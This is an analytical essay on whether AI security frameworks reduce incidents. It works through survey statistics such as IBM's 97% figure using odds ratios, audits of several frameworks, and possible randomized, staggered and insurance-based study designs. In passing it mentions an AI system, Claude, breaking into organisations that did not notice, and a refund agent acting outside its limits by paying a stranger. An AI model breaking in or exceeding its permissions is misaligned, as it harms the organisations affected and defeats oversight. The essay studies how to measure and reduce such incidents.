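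Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) also reports an incident rate of 72% for organisations that were confident about their AI deployments and 33% for the rest. The confident organisations have probably deployed more AI, in more important places, and so have more that can go wrong. The same may be true of organisations that give AI broad access. Teleport writes that one variable, access, "explains everything", but to show this, it would have to compare organisations that use AI to a similar extent.

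The consulting company Infosys compared companies by whether they met its own benchmark for responsible AI. *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* reports that companies meeting the whole benchmark had 39% lower financial losses from AI incidents, and that their incidents were 18% less severe. But only 2% of companies met it in full, and the benchmark includes matters beyond security, such as explainability.

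The 39% also isn't a reduction in the number of incidents. Infosys' *Responsible AI Radar infographic* (2025) describes it as a reduction in incident costs per AI initiative, compared with companies that had implemented only a few of the standards. A company with 30% more initiatives would save less in total:

1 − 0.61 × 1.3 ≈ 21%

### What does IBM's 97% figure mean?

The most quoted statistic on AI security controls comes from IBM's annual data breach study, conducted by the Ponemon Institute. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those had no AI access controls. These figures alone do not show that access controls would have prevented the breaches, because organisations without an AI breach may have lacked the controls just as often.

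If q is the share that lacked controls among organisations without an AI breach, then

odds ratio = (0.97 / 0.03) / (q / (1 − q))

An odds ratio of 1 means organisations with and without the controls were equally likely to have an AI breach. A ratio of 8 means the odds of a breach were eight times as high for organisations without the controls.

| Organisations without an AI breach that lacked controls | Odds ratio |
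|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3 |
| 97% | 1 |
| 90% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 8.1 |
| 60% | 21.6 |

The 97% figure is therefore consistent with access controls that work very well, do nothing, or are associated with more breaches. Few companies had any access controls for AI that year, so a high figure was to be expected.

The 97% is also based on small numbers. The study covered 600 organisations, so the 13% that reported a breach of their AI systems amounts to 78, and only about two of those had AI access controls. If two more of the 78 had had these controls, an odds ratio of 8 would have fallen below 5. Another 8% of the organisations didn't know whether anyone had breached their AI systems.

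The next edition, from IBM (2026), studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The share with an AI breach rose to 21%, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper AI access controls, and that only 40% of all organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data.

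The 40% allows a rough version of the missing comparison. If the other 60% had no such controls, the share without controls among organisations that had no AI breach was

(0.60 − 0.21 × 0.92) / 0.79 ≈ 51%

and the odds ratio is

(0.92 / 0.08) / (0.51 / 0.49) ≈ 11

This is better evidence for access controls than the 97%, but it relies on the assumption that any controls an organisation had were "proper" ones, and some surely weren't. If 80% of all the organisations lacked proper controls, instead of 60%, the odds ratio would be about 3.5.

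Hindsight could also inflate the ratio. An organisation whose chatbot has just leaked customer data is unlikely to describe its access controls as proper, even if it would have done so before the leak.

All 602 organisations had suffered a data breach, so the comparison group contains none that avoided one. Companies in that group may have weaker security than a typical company, which would make the odds ratio too low. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that each breach involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records. The study therefore leaves out small leaks, the very largest breaches, and attacks that expose no records, such as a fraudulent refund.

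Access controls are also only one part of an AI security framework, and a fairly conventional one. The most common causes of the AI breaches in IBM's 2026 study were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations that affected AI workloads (27%). Open-source models and those from outside vendors had similar incident rates. These findings fit the view of ANSSI and its partner agencies that attackers mostly exploit the systems around a model, but they do not show whether the new provisions in AI catalogues, such as records of public training data, prevent incidents.

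### Checking frameworks against past failures

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) examined the frameworks themselves rather than the organisations that use them. Five researchers went line by line through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's privacy regulator, and an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, looking for advice that could weaken security if followed as written. They found 136 security concerns and rated each for likelihood and severity. Four industry experts checked a selection.

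The paper's abstract states that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. This sounds as if a company that follows the framework is open to more than two thirds of attacks. The percentage is really

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns found

so it only describes how serious the researchers thought their own findings were. A document with a single serious flaw would have a gap of 100%, while one with 50 serious flaws and 50 minor ones would have a gap of 50%.

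The paper also gives different figures for NIST, 69.23% in the abstract and 56.41% in the discussion. The counts in the text, 49 of 78 concerns, come to 62.8%.

Madhavan and colleagues' audit of NIST's framework illustrates the gaps with real events, including a 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem and a 2017 data leak at the internet company Cloudflare. NIST published the framework in 2023, so neither company could have been following it. The audit is more useful as criticism of the framework's vague wording. For example, two companies can both claim to keep risks within "acceptable limits" if nobody defines the limits.

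*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) identifies ten ways in which public bodies lose control of AI risks. It rates how well five frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, cover each one. None of the five covers shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval.

This gap could matter, since Baker Donelson reports that the share of incidents in IBM's study that involved shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. But an organisation may still have protection from outside the five documents. For example, SP 800-53, which Salahuddin and colleagues didn't rate, has a control on the use of external systems (AC-20) that an organisation could apply to unapproved chatbots.

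Some of the ratings look unreliable. The paper gives NIST's AI framework the top rating for addressing opaque AI decisions because of its "Explain" function, but the framework has no such function, and the paper correctly lists the four it does have. The paper also includes unclear responsibility for AI among the causes that no framework addresses, although its table rates all five frameworks as partly covering it. Salahuddin and colleagues call their ratings analytical judgements and plan to test them with interviews and case studies.

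A third approach scores an organisation's controls and calculates which attacks remain feasible. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) did this for five open-source AI projects in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, using MITRE ATLAS as the list of attacks. When they raised the scores of a selected set of controls to the maximum, the total risk score fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another.

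Huang and colleagues proved mathematically that stronger controls can never raise the feasibility score in their system, so any change in the score had to be a fall. The falls therefore aren't evidence that the controls work. Huang and colleagues also state that the score doesn't predict incident rates.

### Why can't existing incident data settle the question?

Surveys differ widely on how common AI incidents are, mainly because they count different things. *The Governance Gap* (2026), a survey of 252 technical decision-makers by the investment firm Georgian, counts a model's false answers as incidents if they caused business errors. Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports on a survey that counted only major security incidents.

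| Survey | What counted | Period | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infosys | Any AI-related incident | Two years | 95% |
| Kroll | Security incidents involving AI applications or models | Two years | 76% |
| Georgian | Any AI-related incident, including false answers | One year | 55% |
| Business Today | Major AI-related security incidents | One year | Nearly a third |
| Baker Donelson, on IBM's study | Breaches of AI systems, among organisations with a data breach | One year | 21% |
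| Georgian | Prompt injection or jailbreaks | One year | 14% |

Whether a framework seems to reduce incidents can depend on what counts as an incident. In Georgian's survey, 40% of respondents had an error caused by a false answer, and 14% had a prompt injection or jailbreak. If both count, a security framework could halve the attacks and hardly change the total. Georgian also asked which guardrails companies use, but it doesn't publish incident rates with and without them and notes that its figures don't imply causality.

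Many incidents never enter the data, because public databases of AI incidents depend largely on cases that somebody noticed and publicised. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July knew that Claude had broken in. The established databases of software vulnerabilities were designed for fixed flaws in code, according to *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024), and suit AI systems badly because an AI system's behaviour depends on data and changes over time. The paper calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities, but even a complete one would list weaknesses, not attacks on particular organisations.

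Nobody knows how many AI systems are at risk, so incident counts can't be converted into rates. Suppose companies run 1,000 AI agents one year and have 100 incidents, then run 4,000 the next year and have 200. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen from 10% to 5%. The rise from 13% to 21% in IBM's study could reflect worse security, wider use of AI or both.

The frameworks are also new. IBM's latest data end in February 2026, two months after ETSI's standard took effect and OWASP published its list for agents. NIST's overlays aren't finished. Older documents, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, have been available since 2023, but they are mainly about managing AI rather than securing it.

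A company that adopted a framework in January 2026 couldn't simply compare its incidents before and after, because the threat changed in the same year. Clubic reported in November, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that vulnerability databases had already recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled as well:

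100,000 × 1.4% = 1,400, compared with fewer than 700

If the framework halved the chance that each of these flaws would lead to an incident, the company would have about as many incidents as before and might conclude that the framework had failed.

### A study that could answer the question

To test whether AI security frameworks reduce incidents, researchers would need companies that run at least one AI system and already have ordinary controls, such as multi-factor authentication and tested backups. They would randomly assign half of these companies to also adopt the AI part of a framework, such as the extended and new provisions of ETSI's standard. Since both halves keep their ordinary controls, any difference in incidents would come from what the AI framework adds. If the comparison companies lacked those controls, the study would mostly measure the value of ordinary security.

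A signed policy alone wouldn't count as adoption, so inspectors would check each company's settings every few months. A scoring system like Huang and colleagues' would help, because it rates controls using a project's files instead of a manager's answers.

The researchers would also have to define an incident in advance. They could count any event in which an attacker, or an AI agent acting outside its limits, compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a real system through its AI components. The pump manufacturer's refund agent paying a stranger would count, but a wrong answer about a pump's weight would not. People who don't know which companies adopted the framework should decide the unclear cases.

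Both groups would need the same monitoring to avoid detection bias. The extra monitoring might prevent some incidents in the comparison group, so the study could slightly underestimate the framework's benefit.

Suppose 10% of companies normally have an AI incident each year and the framework reduces this to 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of companies in each group is approximately

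n ≈ 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432

A slightly more exact formula gives 435, or 870 companies in total. That is feasible for a government or a large insurer, but the number rises quickly if conditions are less favourable:

| Situation | Yearly rates the study would see | Companies per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as planned | 10% and 5% | 435 |
| Half the incidents in both groups go unnoticed | 5% and 2.5% | About 900 |
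| Only half the framework group really adopts it | 10% and 7.5% | About 2,000 |
| Incidents are rarer | 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |

Poor adoption therefore hurts the study more than poor detection does, which is another reason to inspect settings. The researchers could also send each company's AI systems harmless test attacks every month. The tests would produce results much sooner than waiting for real incidents, but like clicks on a fake phishing email, they would measure only a step towards harm.

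### Staggered adoption

Many organisations would refuse to take part in a trial if they might never get the framework. In a staggered design, they all get it, but at different times and in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. A government could do this with its local authorities, or a large company with its subsidiaries.

This design also deals with the surge in software flaws, because both groups face it at the same time. Suppose one group adopts the framework at the start of 2027 and the other a year later, and attacks become much more common in the meantime:

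| | Incident rate in 2026 | Incident rate in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts at the start of 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| Adopts at the start of 2028 | 10% | 18% |

Looking only at the early adopters, the framework seems to have reduced incidents by one percentage point. But without it, their rate would probably have risen by eight points, as it did for the others. The estimated effect is

(9 − 10) − (18 − 10) = −9 percentage points

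The comparison could understate the framework's effect if the organisations share systems. For example, if subsidiaries that adopt the framework early persuade the group's IT department to restrict the permissions of a shared AI assistant, the subsidiaries still waiting to adopt it are protected too.

Some rules will make organizations adopt security requirements at different times. When the Pentagon adds AI security requirements to its contracts, each supplier will have to comply from a date that depends partly on when its contract is due, not on how careful it is. If the Pentagon collects incident reports from all of them, researchers could compare suppliers whose contracts change early with similar ones whose contracts change late.

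The EU AI Act offers a weaker opportunity to test whether following a framework reduces incidents. Its cybersecurity duties start eight months earlier for listed uses, such as recruitment, than for safety components, so researchers could compare incidents in the two groups during that gap. But the two kinds of system face different attacks, and many providers will prepare before they have to.

### Insurance data

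Insurers already have much of what the surveys lack. They know how many companies they cover, so they can calculate incident rates, and they investigate losses before they pay. An insurer could add questions to its application form about how many AI systems the company runs, which of them read text from strangers, which can move money or change files, and which controls protect them. It could then inspect a random sample of companies to check how accurate the answers are.

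Comparing claims by these answers would still leave selection bias. The insurer could avoid this by offering free help with an AI framework to a random half of its customers. It would then compare the claims of everyone who got the offer with those of everyone who didn't, whether or not they adopted the framework.

Suppose 60% of the companies with the offer adopt the framework, compared with 20% of the others, and their yearly incident rates are 8% and 10%. The offer changed what 40% of companies did, so for those companies the estimated effect is

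(8 − 10) / 0.40 = −5 percentage points

Gandal, Moore and colleagues used the same calculation on the Israeli survey, but here the encouragement is assigned at random. The drawback is that the insurer would need about 3,200 companies in each group to detect a difference between 8% and 10%.

A study that counted only paid insurance claims would need to cover far more customers, because cyber claims of any kind are already rare and AI incidents can make up only part of them. Several insurers would have to pool their data and ask customers to report incidents that cost too little to claim for. Customers may hesitate if they expect reporting to raise their premiums, so the insurers would have to promise in writing that these reports won't affect the price.
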